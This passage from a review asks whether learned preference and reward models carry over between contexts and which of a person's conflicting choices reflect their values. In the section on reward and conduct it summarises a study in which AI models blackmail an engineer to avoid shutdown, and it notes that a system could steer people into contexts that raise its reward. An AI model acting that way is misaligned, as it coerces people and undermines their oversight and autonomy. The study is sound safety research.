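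These figures come from a single game, so they show which model describes that game most efficiently, not which one transfers best. Cueva's work on gambles shows that a model's flexibility also depends on the experiment. If payoffs vary little, changing how sharply the value of money levels off barely changes the predictions. A parameter can therefore have little effect in the games used to estimate it but strongly affect predictions elsewhere, as the assumed value of money did in Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe's ultimatum predictions.

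### Separating the motives

If a model leaves out a motive, that motive's effect will show up in the estimates of the others. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, investigated which motives a utility function needs. They used dictator games with two options, each giving a payoff of 1 to 5 to the chooser and to the other player, which makes 5⁴, or 625, possible games. Because the total payout varies, many of these games can separate altruism from a dislike of inequality, which dividing a fixed £10 can't do.

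The researchers compared 526 utility functions, penalising complexity, and selected one with seven parameters. They estimated that most people give some weight to a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much to their own. People also disliked being ahead more than being behind, the opposite of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. A model without separate parameters for these two feelings could not have represented this difference.

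The selected function also fits the earlier explanation for the inequality-aversion model's wrong threshold at Royal Holloway, because Stanley and colleagues found that people's sensitivity to inequality grows faster than the inequality itself. If guilt grows with the gap raised to the power γ, halving the gap from £20 to £10 divides the guilt by 2^γ, and a second mover should cooperate only if

β > 0.15 × 2^γ

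Raising γ from 1 to 1.74 raises the threshold from the original 0.3 to 0.5, which would bring the predicted number of cooperators much closer to the actual number. The extra parameter still wouldn't help identify who cooperates.

All the choices in this study came from two-option dictator games. They support the seven-parameter function as a description of how people choose in such games, including ones with payoffs a person hasn't seen before, but they can't show that the same parameters would predict trust or punishment, which also depend on beliefs and on how other people have behaved.

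### When an extra motive helps

Adding a motive to a model is most likely to improve its predictions in a new game when the original choices make it possible to distinguish that motive from the others, as they do if payoffs vary in several independent ways. The motive must also be able to affect behaviour in the new game, and the affordances proposed by Thielmann and colleagues can help researchers check this. Finally, the model's rule for how the motive affects behaviour must be roughly right.

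The estimate for each person must also be precise enough to improve on the population average. Suppose people's true guilt parameters have variance s² and the system estimates each one with error variance e². The mean squared error for guilt is e² if the system uses these estimates as they are, and s² if it uses the average for everyone. Individual estimates therefore help only if e² is smaller than s², which means their reliability, s²/(s² + e²), must be above 0.5.

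Haesevoets and colleagues found that a single round of the prisoner's dilemma had a reliability of 0.36 in their experiment. At that reliability, e² is 1.78 times s², so using the estimates unadjusted is worse than ignoring the motive. A system can reduce the error to 0.64 times s² by shrinking each estimate towards the average, with less reliable estimates shrunk more. Sorting people into a few types, as Bruhin and colleagues did, has a similar benefit. The search for the closest trait profile includes no such adjustment, so a few noisy choices can give a person an extreme profile. This may partly explain why the profiles with five traits did so badly.

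Researchers could test for this with the data Jackson and colleagues already have. They could choose the set of traits using nine of the game roles, predict choices in the tenth, and repeat this with each role left out in turn. If the chosen traits predicted those choices better than one average profile for everyone did, the improvement would have to come from knowing something about each person.

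## Do reward models carry preferences from one context to another?

Developers of language models usually learn what people want by showing them two answers to a prompt and asking which is better. They use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores answers. The fit typically relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that someone prefers one answer to the other depends on the difference between their scores. Developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, including to prompts for which nobody compared answers. Robots can learn in much the same way from people's comparisons of two movements or positions.

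The topic, the person, or what the person wants can change between the comparisons used to train a reward model and the model's later use. Suppose a woman compares answers to cooking questions and always picks the shorter one. If she asks about gardening and still wants short answers, only the topic has changed. If her brother asks about cooking and wants long answers, the person has changed. If she asks about a medical diagnosis and wants every detail, what she wants has changed along with the topic. A system that has learned "this user likes short answers" will do well with the gardening question and badly with her diagnosis. It can't learn what her brother wants from comparisons on more topics if everyone making them likes short answers. Knowing who is asking also won't tell it that she wants more detail about her health.

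Most tests of reward models cover a new topic, a new person or a newly stated request. They measure transfer by how often the model picks the answer that the person would prefer.

### When the user says what they want

The task should be easiest when the prompt states the preference. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 such test cases, built from existing prompts for chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each case, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, and a new prompt to suit each answer. In a case about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. Every prompt also has two paraphrases.

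Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best at choosing between two answers was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best at choosing among all four was right 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. That model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three phrasings of a request only 16% of the time. Another model was almost as accurate and did so 58% of the time, so a model can have a good average score and still make very unstable judgements.

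Language models wrote the prompts and answers for this test, and the researchers checked a fifth of the cases by hand. No users took part. The test measured how well reward models follow a preference they are given, so the results don't show whether the models can infer one that is unstated.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave six models, some of them ordinary language models acting as judges, a profile of the user. Each profile combined one of 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, with one of 16 sets of style preferences, such as for warm or cold responses and long or short ones. Pairing these profiles with several versions of 24 conversations produced 165,888 comparisons.

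With a full profile of about 200 statements about values and four about style, the best model was right about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, partly because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when it saw just those statements. The gap of about 25 percentage points therefore mainly reflects how much trouble the models had finding the relevant statements in a long profile. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at this.

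The models also favoured style over values. When one answer matched the user's values, the other matched their preferred style, and the instructions didn't say which to prioritise, the models picked the style match about two thirds of the time. The bias remained when the profile had four statements of each kind. Such a system could seem well adapted to someone because it gets the tone right, while giving answers that conflict with their values.

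EVALUESTEER also assumes, without testing it, that the values people state in a survey carry over to conversation. The survey answers determine which response counts as correct, so a simulated user always wants what the survey respondent said they valued. A real person who says in a survey that God is unimportant in their life may still want an answer that takes faith seriously when they are writing to a religious relative. The benchmark would count that answer as a mistake. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences depend on context and sometimes conflict with their stated values.

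### Learning from past choices

People rarely provide a complete profile, so a personalised reward model usually has to learn from their earlier choices. A common method is in-context learning, in which developers add some of the person's past comparisons to the model's input without changing its parameters. The model should then infer the person's preferences and score new answers accordingly.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether models learn from the labels on a user's past comparisons. They gave each model four past comparisons and recorded which of two new answers it predicted the user would prefer. Then they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of the comparisons without changing the text. They used only swaps after which every simulated user who fitted the relabelled comparisons would prefer the other new answer. A model that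 had learned from the labels should therefore always have changed its prediction, but the models changed only 14.05% of the predictions they had initially got right.

The models used the examples, but apparently not the preferences in them. On one dataset, adding the past comparisons raised a model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new prompts was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a user had asked before. Instructing the models to pay attention to the labels raised the share of changed predictions from 7% to 9% on one dataset and lowered it from 21% to 8% on another.

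These models were very small, with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow the labels more reliably. But the check takes few resources, and developers could run it on any personalised reward model before relying on it.

Wang and colleagues propose test-time training, which changes a small part of the model's parameters for each user. The model represents each past answer as a list of numbers. For each comparison, the method subtracts the rejected answer's numbers from the chosen answer's, and the results determine how the parameters change. In a simplified version of the method, the effect on a new answer's score is proportional to

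sum over past comparisons of (chosen − rejected) · new answer

The dot means multiplying the numbers in the same positions and adding the results, so an answer's score rises if it resembles the chosen answers and falls if it resembles the rejected ones.

Suppose the numbers stand for warmth and length, and someone chose a warm, long answer (1, 1) over a cold, short one (0, 0). The difference is (1, 1), so a new warm, short answer (1, 0) and a new cold, long one (0, 1) each gain 1 point. The history doesn't show which quality the person liked, the same ambiguity as in Anna and Ben's choices over £10. If the person also chose a warm, short answer over a cold, long one, the second difference is (1, −1) and the sum is (2, 0). The warm, short answer then gains 2 points and the cold, long one gains none.

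Reversing all the labels exactly reverses this adjustment, but it doesn't always change the prediction. If an answer starts with a 2-point lead and the history adds 1, reversing the labels subtracts 1 instead, so the answer still leads by 1. In the experiments, reversing the labels changed 77.81% of the method's initially correct predictions. With the smaller model, accuracy on new prompts rose from 53% to 75% on a dataset with two simulated users, and from 51% to 61% on one with 120.

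The method assumes that a person likes the same qualities in every context, and that the model represents those qualities in the same way across topics. The first assumption is false for the woman in the earlier example. The more recipes she compares, the more the method will lower the score of a detailed answer about her diagnosis.

### What response times add

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, also want a model that can infer a new person's reward from a few examples without retraining. They assume that everyone cares about the same known features and that people differ only in how they weight them.

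The simplified model averages the evidence from past choices and converts the average into weights with a fixed linear rule. This causes a problem because choices become less informative as preferences get stronger. In the table below, a person chooses between two options that differ by one unit of some feature. The average choice counts 1 when the person picks the option with more of the feature and −1 when they pick the other. Times are in the model's own units.

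| True weight on the feature | How often the person picks the option with more of it | Average choice | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.12 |

A linear rule that correctly converts 0.46 into a weight of 1 would convert 0.96 into about 2.1 instead of 4. This would distort estimates of altruism. Suppose someone puts a weight of 4 on her own payoff and 1 on a stranger's, and the choices vary one payoff at a time. She values a pound for the stranger as much as 25p for herself, but the rule would give a figure of about 48p.

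Response times can correct this because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Sun and colleagues use a standard model of decision-making in which evidence builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold, and builds up faster when one option is much better. In that model,

difference in value = average choice / (2 × average response time)

For the rows of the table, this gives 0.46 / 0.46 = 1 and 0.96 / 0.24 = 4, which are the true weights.

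Sun and colleagues say that adapting to new people from binary choices alone is impossible, but their proof covers only models with a fixed linear rule. Under the same assumptions, logistic regression could recover the weights from enough varied choices, because choosing an option 98% of the time rather than 73% indicates a stronger preference. Response times make preferences identifiable in this simple type of model, but they aren't the only way to learn how strongly someone prefers an option.

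The method also helped with real data from 42 people, who chose between options that would each give them one of two foods at random. The researchers treated a few participants as a new type of person and trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the rest. With 16 examples from the new people, accuracy was 71% when response times were included and 63% when they weren't. All the choices were about food, so this tests transfer to new people, not to a new context.

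Response times could also stop reflecting strength of preference in a new context. If the woman takes longer to compare medical answers because they contain more text, the method will underestimate how much she cares about the difference between them. The theory also relies on averaging choices and response times over many people who share exactly the same reward, which a system learning one person's values can't do.

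### When context changes what matters

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, study cases where the same person wants different things in different contexts. They suggest that the person's underlying preference often stays the same while the context changes how much a feature matters, which they call its salience. For example, someone who cares about safety wants a robot to keep away from a hot stove but doesn't mind if it passes close to a cold one.

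Suppose a robot can carry a utensil straight past someone or take a detour, which loses 2 points. The person's weight on keeping a safe distance is 3, and the salience of distance is 1 for a knife and 0.1 for a spoon. Passing close with the knife loses 3 × 1 = 3 points, so the robot should take the detour. Passing close with the spoon loses 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 points, so the robot should go straight. A learner that had seen only knives and ignored sharpness would take the detour with the spoon too.

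Ordinary choices can't separate the weight from the salience, because only their product affects behaviour. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues solve this with two kinds of question. The robot first asks the user to compare two situations on a single feature, such as how well it keeps its distance from a person. The user can also answer that the two are equal, which helps the robot learn when a feature doesn't matter. The robot uses these answers to learn a version of the feature adjusted for context. It then asks which situation the user prefers overall and learns the weights from those answers. If the user's priorities change, the robot can keep the adjusted features and learn only new weights.

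In simulations with a robot arm, the method needed up to ten times fewer overall preference questions than methods that learned about context indirectly. With only 5 to 10 such questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. Its advantage was smaller when context affected all three features in a task instead of one. The simulated people's rewards were weighted sums of context-adjusted features, exactly as the method assumes. The results therefore show how efficiently it learns if that assumption is true.

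Twelve people then taught the method how the right distance from a person or a stove depends on context. They rated versions trained on 25, 50 or 100 of their answers, and preferred all of them to a version that ignored context. Ratings levelled off after 50 answers. Six people described much the same rule for keeping a distance from a person, but the other six gave five variations of it, so a rule learned from the average participant would have been slightly wrong for many of them. The study shows that people can teach a robot how context matters to them, but the researchers did not test whether the learned features carry over to a new task.

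The method assumes that the weights stay constant across contexts and that context affects each feature separately. It could attribute the drop in Anna's altruism weight between two games to a change in salience, with her concern for others staying the same but being less salient in the second game. To predict her choice in a third game, a system would still have to learn how salient the stranger's payoff is there. People can probably say when a hot stove matters, but they may be less accurate about when other people's interests matter to them, because many would like to think that they always do.

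### The same people in several domains

Simulated users have the same preferences in every context because researchers program them that way. A benchmark built on them can show that a method recovers a fixed preference, but not whether real people have one, how much their preferences change between contexts, or how much accuracy a system would lose as a result. Answering these questions requires having the same people judge several kinds of thing, just as a within-subject study has the same people play several games. Few machine learning studies do this, and most of those concern taste or opinion rather than generosity.

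The largest study is *XPASS-Vis* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026). They had 129 people each rate the beauty of more than 200 artworks, 200 fashion photographs and 200 videos of landscapes. They then trained models on people's ratings in one domain and predicted their ratings in another, without using any ratings from the new domain. The best method's predictions correlated at 0.28 with the actual ratings, about 60% of the correlation achieved by a model trained on ratings from the new domain.

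Hayashi and colleagues see this as encouraging evidence that personal taste carries over, but the correlation could also come from tastes that most people share. Agreement between raters, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.19 to 0.24. At that level, a perfect forecast of the average rating would have a correlation of roughly 0.44 to 0.49 (the square roots of 0.19 and 0.24) with one person's ratings. A model could therefore reach 0.28 without using any information about the individual. Showing that personal taste transfers requires a model that predicts a person's ratings better than a good forecast of the average does.

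*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) makes that comparison for new items of the same kind. Its models give each person their own weights on a shared set of dimensions, and the researchers measured how much this improves on a model of the whole population. For artworks and photographs, the improvement was as large for images nobody had rated during training as for other ratings of the training images. It was 0.01 or less for two sets of face images on which people largely agreed, and the researchers detected none for smells. Personal taste in pictures can therefore carry over to new pictures, but this is a much smaller change of context than going from paintings to clothes.

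In *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), fifteen people decided whether an AI shopping agent should buy something without asking, check first or not buy it. A model trained on a person's own decisions usually predicted their other decisions much better than one trained on everyone else's. For one participant, the researchers also trained a model in one domain and tested it in another. It scored 0.83 to 0.91 within a domain but 0.31 to 0.32 across domains, about the same as random guessing among three answers. The researchers conclude that the same factors matter in both domains but that a person's sensitivity to them differs. That would contradict the assumption of constant weights, but one person's results are weak evidence.

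Opinions may carry over better. In *HugAgent* (2025), GPT-4o predicted the views of four people. It was most accurate when given information about a person's views in the same domain, less accurate with information from another domain, and least accurate with none. The order was the same for every person in all five runs. These twenty results aren't independent, because they come from only four people, but if all six possible orders were equally likely, all four people would show this one about once in 1,300 times. One would expect this order if views were partly specific to a domain and partly general.

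Information from another domain can also do harm. *PACIFIC* (2026) gave language models preference statements from other domains and asked them which of four answers a user would prefer. The statements helped when they reflected the same personality trait as the question, but unrelated ones could distract the models and lower their accuracy. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) reports that a written summary of a user's preferences, drawn from their choices among recommended items, improved personalisation in dialogue more than competing methods. A summary could help by leaving out distracting details, but it could also leave out the conditions under which a preference holds, such as the exception in "short answers, except about my health".

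None of these studies tests whether a reward model fitted to a person's social choices in one context predicts the same person's choices in another. A study could test this by having the same people compare answers in two social contexts, such as dividing an inheritance and sharing out work in a team. As with the cooking and donation games, the model would have to predict choices better than both a group average and a small trial in the new domain.

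### From a good reward to good conduct

Even if a reward is right in a new context, the language model trained on it may not behave accordingly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this problem at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They used fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own could reach its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

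Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant behaved well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Adding explanations of the assistant's values and ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. More examples reduced it further, but training on such close matches to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of audits. A different dataset, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, matched the improvement on the test with 28 times less text and also led to better results on an audit. Most of these experiments used examples of good answers instead of a reward model, but they report similar effects from reinforcement learning with the same prompts.

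In the first experiment, every example showed acceptable behaviour, so the weak result came from what the model learned from the examples. Another result points to a fault in the reward itself. When the researchers selected training examples with the preference model they were using to train Claude at the time, the results were even worse. They think this model, like Claude at that stage, was a poor judge of how an AI should behave in such dilemmas. Until then, Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, in which the AI doesn't act on its own.

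Developers can tell these two faults apart by checking how the reward model scores good and bad actions in the new context. If it scores the bad action higher, they need better comparisons from that context. If it scores the good action higher but the trained model still chooses the bad one, they need to change the training.

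## When a person's choices conflict between contexts, which should count as the person's values?

Suppose a woman always gives a stranger £4 out of £10 when a colleague is watching, and always keeps the whole £10 when she is alone. A model that has learned this pattern can predict her choices perfectly. But if she asks an AI system to divide £10 for her, perfect predictions don't settle whether it should give the stranger £4. She may value generosity but give in to temptation when alone, or she may want to keep the money and give only to avoid embarrassment.

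### Five explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner", the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

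If the woman can only give £4 or keep everything, at least five explanations fit what she does. The last two columns show which choice would satisfy her under each explanation.

| What she wants | How she chooses | Best for her when watched | Best for her when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| To look generous when watched, and otherwise to have the money | Picks what she wants most | Give | Keep |
| To give | Yields to temptation when alone | Give | Give |
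| To keep the money | Yields to embarrassment when watched | Keep | Keep |
| To keep the money when watched and give when alone | Picks what she wants least | Keep | Give |
| Nothing in particular | Just behaves this way | Either | Either |

Observing her in more situations wouldn't help. A second environment can reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping, but only if the learner knows how people turn rewards into choices. Here the learner doesn't know, so each new situation adds another choice that all five explanations can account for. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

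They also cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about how much a system can lose through this ignorance. Whatever the system does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that behaviour alone can't rule out.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits, but that preference gives little reason to choose the first row of the table over the fourth, even though the fourth looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward function and the planner. By this measure, the two rows are about equally simple, because a programmer only has to reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner minimise instead of maximise to turn one into the other.

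The fifth row may be simpler than most of the others. Every explanation has to reproduce the woman's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The fifth row is that program plus a line specifying that she wants nothing. The second and third rows need more detail, such as how strong the temptation is and when it occurs. Real biases involve a lot of this detail. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

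Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than degenerate ones. They also assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. But even if the sensible explanation were very simple, the same explanation with its signs reversed would be nearly as simple.

### Evidence that could rule explanations out

People often agree when they judge what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Even the weak assumption that people want something and usually try to get it lets us discard the last two rows of the table. That leaves the first three, which are the ones people would argue about.

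*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a stronger assumption, resource rationality, which is that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. On this view, mistakes should be most common when thinking takes a lot of time or effort, and a choice made after long deliberation is better evidence of what someone wants. If the woman gives more when she has ten minutes alone to decide than when she has ten seconds, that supports the temptation explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas and thought they would be extremely difficult to put into practice. Resource rationality also can't show which of her two choices reflects her values if thinking longer changes neither.

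How a person reaches a decision is also evidence of their values. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is playing as if his is even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want to win money, and call because her cards make a win likely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and call because his confidence suggests she will lose. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see which information it uses. Since she is human, we would first have to work out what the activity in her brain represents, which requires further assumptions.

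### Four accounts of the conflict

On the first account, the woman has one stable preference and sometimes fails to act on it. The best argument for this is that noise can hide consistency, as it did when Haesevoets and colleagues used only one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Economists have often favoured such explanations. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes how Robert Strotz, in 1955, explained people's inconsistent plans by how they discount the future, while treating their underlying preferences as fixed.

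This account would be less plausible if she made the same conflicting choices every time and stood by both after seeing them side by side. Carelessness, at least, doesn't seem to explain most of the reversals Mullett and colleagues found. But people's judgments of their own choices can be unstable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after the researchers argued for one of the answers.

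A person whose choices conflict between contexts may have several real preferences, each tied to a context. People often have good reasons to treat situations differently, such as giving more to someone who has helped them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people readily trade one value against another in narrow contexts, such as quality against cost when buying groceries, but may have no consistent way of making such trade-offs across their whole lives. This account looks weaker if the person's choices depend on something she considers irrelevant, such as the order of the options. It is also unnecessary if a single extra motive, such as concern for her reputation, explains her choices in every context.

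A third possibility is that people construct their preferences while choosing. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for ordinary goods. Once people have a particular number in mind, however, their choices can be perfectly consistent, a pattern known as coherent arbitrariness. Consistent choices in one context therefore don't prove that a preference existed beforehand. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that an AI system could score well on satisfying people's preferences by shaping what they come to want.

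In its extreme form, this account can't explain why most of Bruhin and colleagues' participants were still in the same type three months later. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend a more moderate version, in which people evaluate the options by separate values, such as kindness and honesty, and then weigh these evaluations against each other to decide. The values can stay the same even if the weighing changes between situations.

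The fourth account is that she is following norms. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (Capraro, 2018) describes an earlier experiment that supports this. Participants chose between 13 cents for each of three people and a split of 15, 23 and 13 cents. Labelling one option the "nice" choice strongly affected what people chose, and those who chose the "nice" option also tended to be more altruistic in the dictator game and more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma.

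People largely agree about what is right in the ultimatum game, so norms should explain their choices there too. When Capraro asked, 92% said that offering half was the morally right thing to do, and 72% said that half was the right minimum to accept. Yet he concluded from a further experiment that a general desire to do the right thing had no causal effect on offers or rejections, and that inequality aversion explained them better. This is evidence against a pure norms account, although Capraro inferred people's motives from how their choices in two games were related. He also cites a study in which people rejected offers less often when the researchers called rejection "payoff reduction".

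*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) connects norms with constructed preferences. It treats a person's decision as a kind of vote among competing influences, such as the person's different identities. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. If decisions work like votes, even a careful person may choose inconsistently.

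The evidence best fits a mixed account in which people have lasting concerns, but the situation changes how much weight they give each one. This would explain why correlations between games are usually positive but modest. But it leaves open whether a system should use the weights the woman applies in public or in private.

### Deciding which choices count

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) argue that a person's choices can guide a decision made on their behalf simply because the person made those choices, whether or not they reveal a deeper goal. This approach avoids the question of what the person really wants.

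They describe a choice situation by its options and its "ancillary conditions", which are features that may affect the choice but aren't part of what the person gets. Examples include which option is the default and whether the person has just seen an irrelevant number. A person "unambiguously chooses" one option over another if she never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

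Suppose the woman can give £0, £4 or £9. She picks £4 when watched and £0 when alone, and she never picks £9 if either of the others is available. Under this rule, £0 and £4 both beat £9, but neither beats the other. A system that follows the rule would never give £9 for her, but the rule doesn't determine whether it should give £0 or £4.

This ranking cannot contain a cycle. If A ranked above B, B above C and C above A, she could never pick any of them when choosing among the three, yet she has to pick something. Whatever she picks in a situation that counts also remains an acceptable option under the ranking, because nothing else available can rank above it.

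The rule is more decisive if analysts exclude some situations. She should keep the money if only her private choices count, and give £4 if only her public ones do. Analysts need more than the choices themselves to justify an exclusion. Bernheim and Rangel allow exclusions, for example when a situation confuses or manipulates people, but they want analysts to state their reasons openly and base them on objective criteria where possible.

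They suggest separating ancillary conditions from the options by imagining that somebody else makes the decision. A red car is still red whoever chooses it, so its colour is part of the option. Being watched while choosing is an ancillary condition, because nobody will be watching the woman choose if an AI system divides the money. But if her colleague will later hear how much she gave, that is a consequence for her and should count as part of the option. If an analyst instead treated every feature of a situation as part of the option, no option would ever appear in two situations, and her past choices would give no guidance about new ones.

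### When choosing changes how people feel

This method works poorly when people care about the act of choosing itself. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) gives the example of Norma, who always divides money equally with a friend but secretly wishes someone else would give her all of it.

Suppose, for example, that Norma has £10 to divide, and taking all of it would make her feel guilt as bad as losing £6. Taking everything is then worth £10 − £6 = £4 to her, and an equal split is worth £5, so she splits the money. If somebody else gave her everything, she would feel no guilt, and the outcome would be worth £10 to her. We couldn't learn this from any of her choices, because even if she could hand the decision to someone who was certain to give her the £10, she would feel responsible for doing so.

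To test how much such feelings matter, Bernheim and colleagues had 2,365 people divide a few dollars with a partner in seven dictator games. The share choosing the fairer option was lowest, at 32%, when it paid them $2 and their partner $0.50 instead of $4 and nothing. It was highest, at 83%, when it paid $2 each instead of $2.50 for them and nothing for their partner. Participants rated each option on seven scales, including guilt, pride and financial satisfaction, and also rated divisions that a computer had chosen for them.

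The researchers estimated how much weight people gave to each feeling. Weights estimated from a different kind of game, in which people could opt out of deciding, predicted choices in the dictator games very well. These predictions also used people's ratings of the dictator game options, which most participants gave after choosing. The weights therefore transferred to the dictator games, but people's choices could still be a poor guide to what they would want someone else to choose for them. Participants benefited more from a given division when the computer had chosen it, and the difference was larger for less equal divisions. Some people who choose the fair division would therefore be better off if the computer gave them the selfish one.

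This conclusion depends on the assumption that outcomes matter to people only through their own feelings. That assumption doesn't hold for someone who wants her friend to have money even if she will never find out whether he got it. Norma could also feel better off without thinking the outcome was right. She might believe her guilt is justified and want an equal split whoever decides.

### Should AI systems aim to satisfy preferences at all?

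Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI developers should treat preferences as evidence of people's values, not as the target of alignment. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another, and it is hard to know how to extend that ranking to new options without knowing the person's reasons. Some options may also be impossible to rank, such as staying in a democracy while facing a serious risk of poverty or moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. And people can adapt their preferences to oppressive conditions, so satisfying those preferences may be a poor way to help them.

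A system could learn a separate reward function for each context, but if it also adds up rewards across contexts, it could have an incentive to influence which context a person is in. If it gets 10 points for serving the woman's private preference and 6 for serving her public one, it has an incentive to keep her in private situations, whether or not she wants to be there. Designing the system not to rank one series of contexts above another might solve this, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to do so at scale.

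They propose aligning each system with standards that suit its role. A good assistant, for example, would not assume that a preference from one context holds in another, would leave hard choices to the person, and would refuse to harm others. In their view, reward models for language models already work somewhat like this, because the people comparing answers mostly judge which is more helpful or truthful, not which they would want for themselves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this point and adds that these judgements can go out of date, because they are fixed once developers have collected them.

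One reply is that a system could satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but it doesn't resolve cases where a well-informed person's preferences still change or conflict. A more serious objection is that values are no easier to observe than preferences. If we don't know how the woman's values produce her choices, her behaviour is as compatible with valuing kindness as with valuing reputation. Appealing to her deeper values could also become an excuse for overruling her, which Bernheim and Rangel's approach is designed to prevent.

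The argument against training AI to match a person's preferences is strongest when her choices conflict, because the goal is then not well defined. But we can't tell from standards for a good assistant which choice she would endorse either. Those standards are mainly a reason for the system to ask her.

### Forecasting, acting for someone and setting rules

A charity that wants to know how much a street collection will raise only needs to predict what people will give. It can record that the woman gives in public and not in private, and it doesn't need to know which of the five explanations in the table is correct.

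A system that acts for her also needs to justify following one choice over the other. It can rely on what she does consistently, such as never giving £9, then show her the two conflicting choices and ask which to follow. Until she answers, it should keep the money, because it can still give £4 later but may not be able to get a gift back. Asking directly won't work for Norma, who will ask for an equal split because the question makes her responsible. Asking how she would feel if someone else had decided would reveal more, provided she answers honestly.

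A good record in familiar situations isn't enough to show that such a system has learned what she values. *Choice via AI* (2026) proves that all of an AI's recommendations can agree with a person's preferences even if its underlying preferences differ from hers. Developers should therefore also test it in unfamiliar situations before letting it spend her money.

Rules that cover many people also have to handle conflicts between those people. Norma's wish for the whole £10 matters when deciding what is good for her, but it doesn't settle what her friend should get. One traditional solution is to add up everyone's utilities, each with a fixed weight, but this requires a way to compare one person's gains with another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer standards negotiated by the people affected, since agreeing on a few rules should be easier than agreeing on a ranking of all outcomes. *Position*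 (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, objects that negotiators with bad values may endorse those values. It proposes a minimum standard that no negotiation can override, although people would still have to agree on what that standard includes.

Whoever sets the rules may also choose the context in which people decide. The woman will give £4 if her employer makes an office collection public, and nothing if it is anonymous. A good forecast will show that the public collection raises more money, but not whether it is fair to pressure her this way. To judge that, the employer would have to ask the staff which arrangement they could accept and consider how much the recipients need the money.
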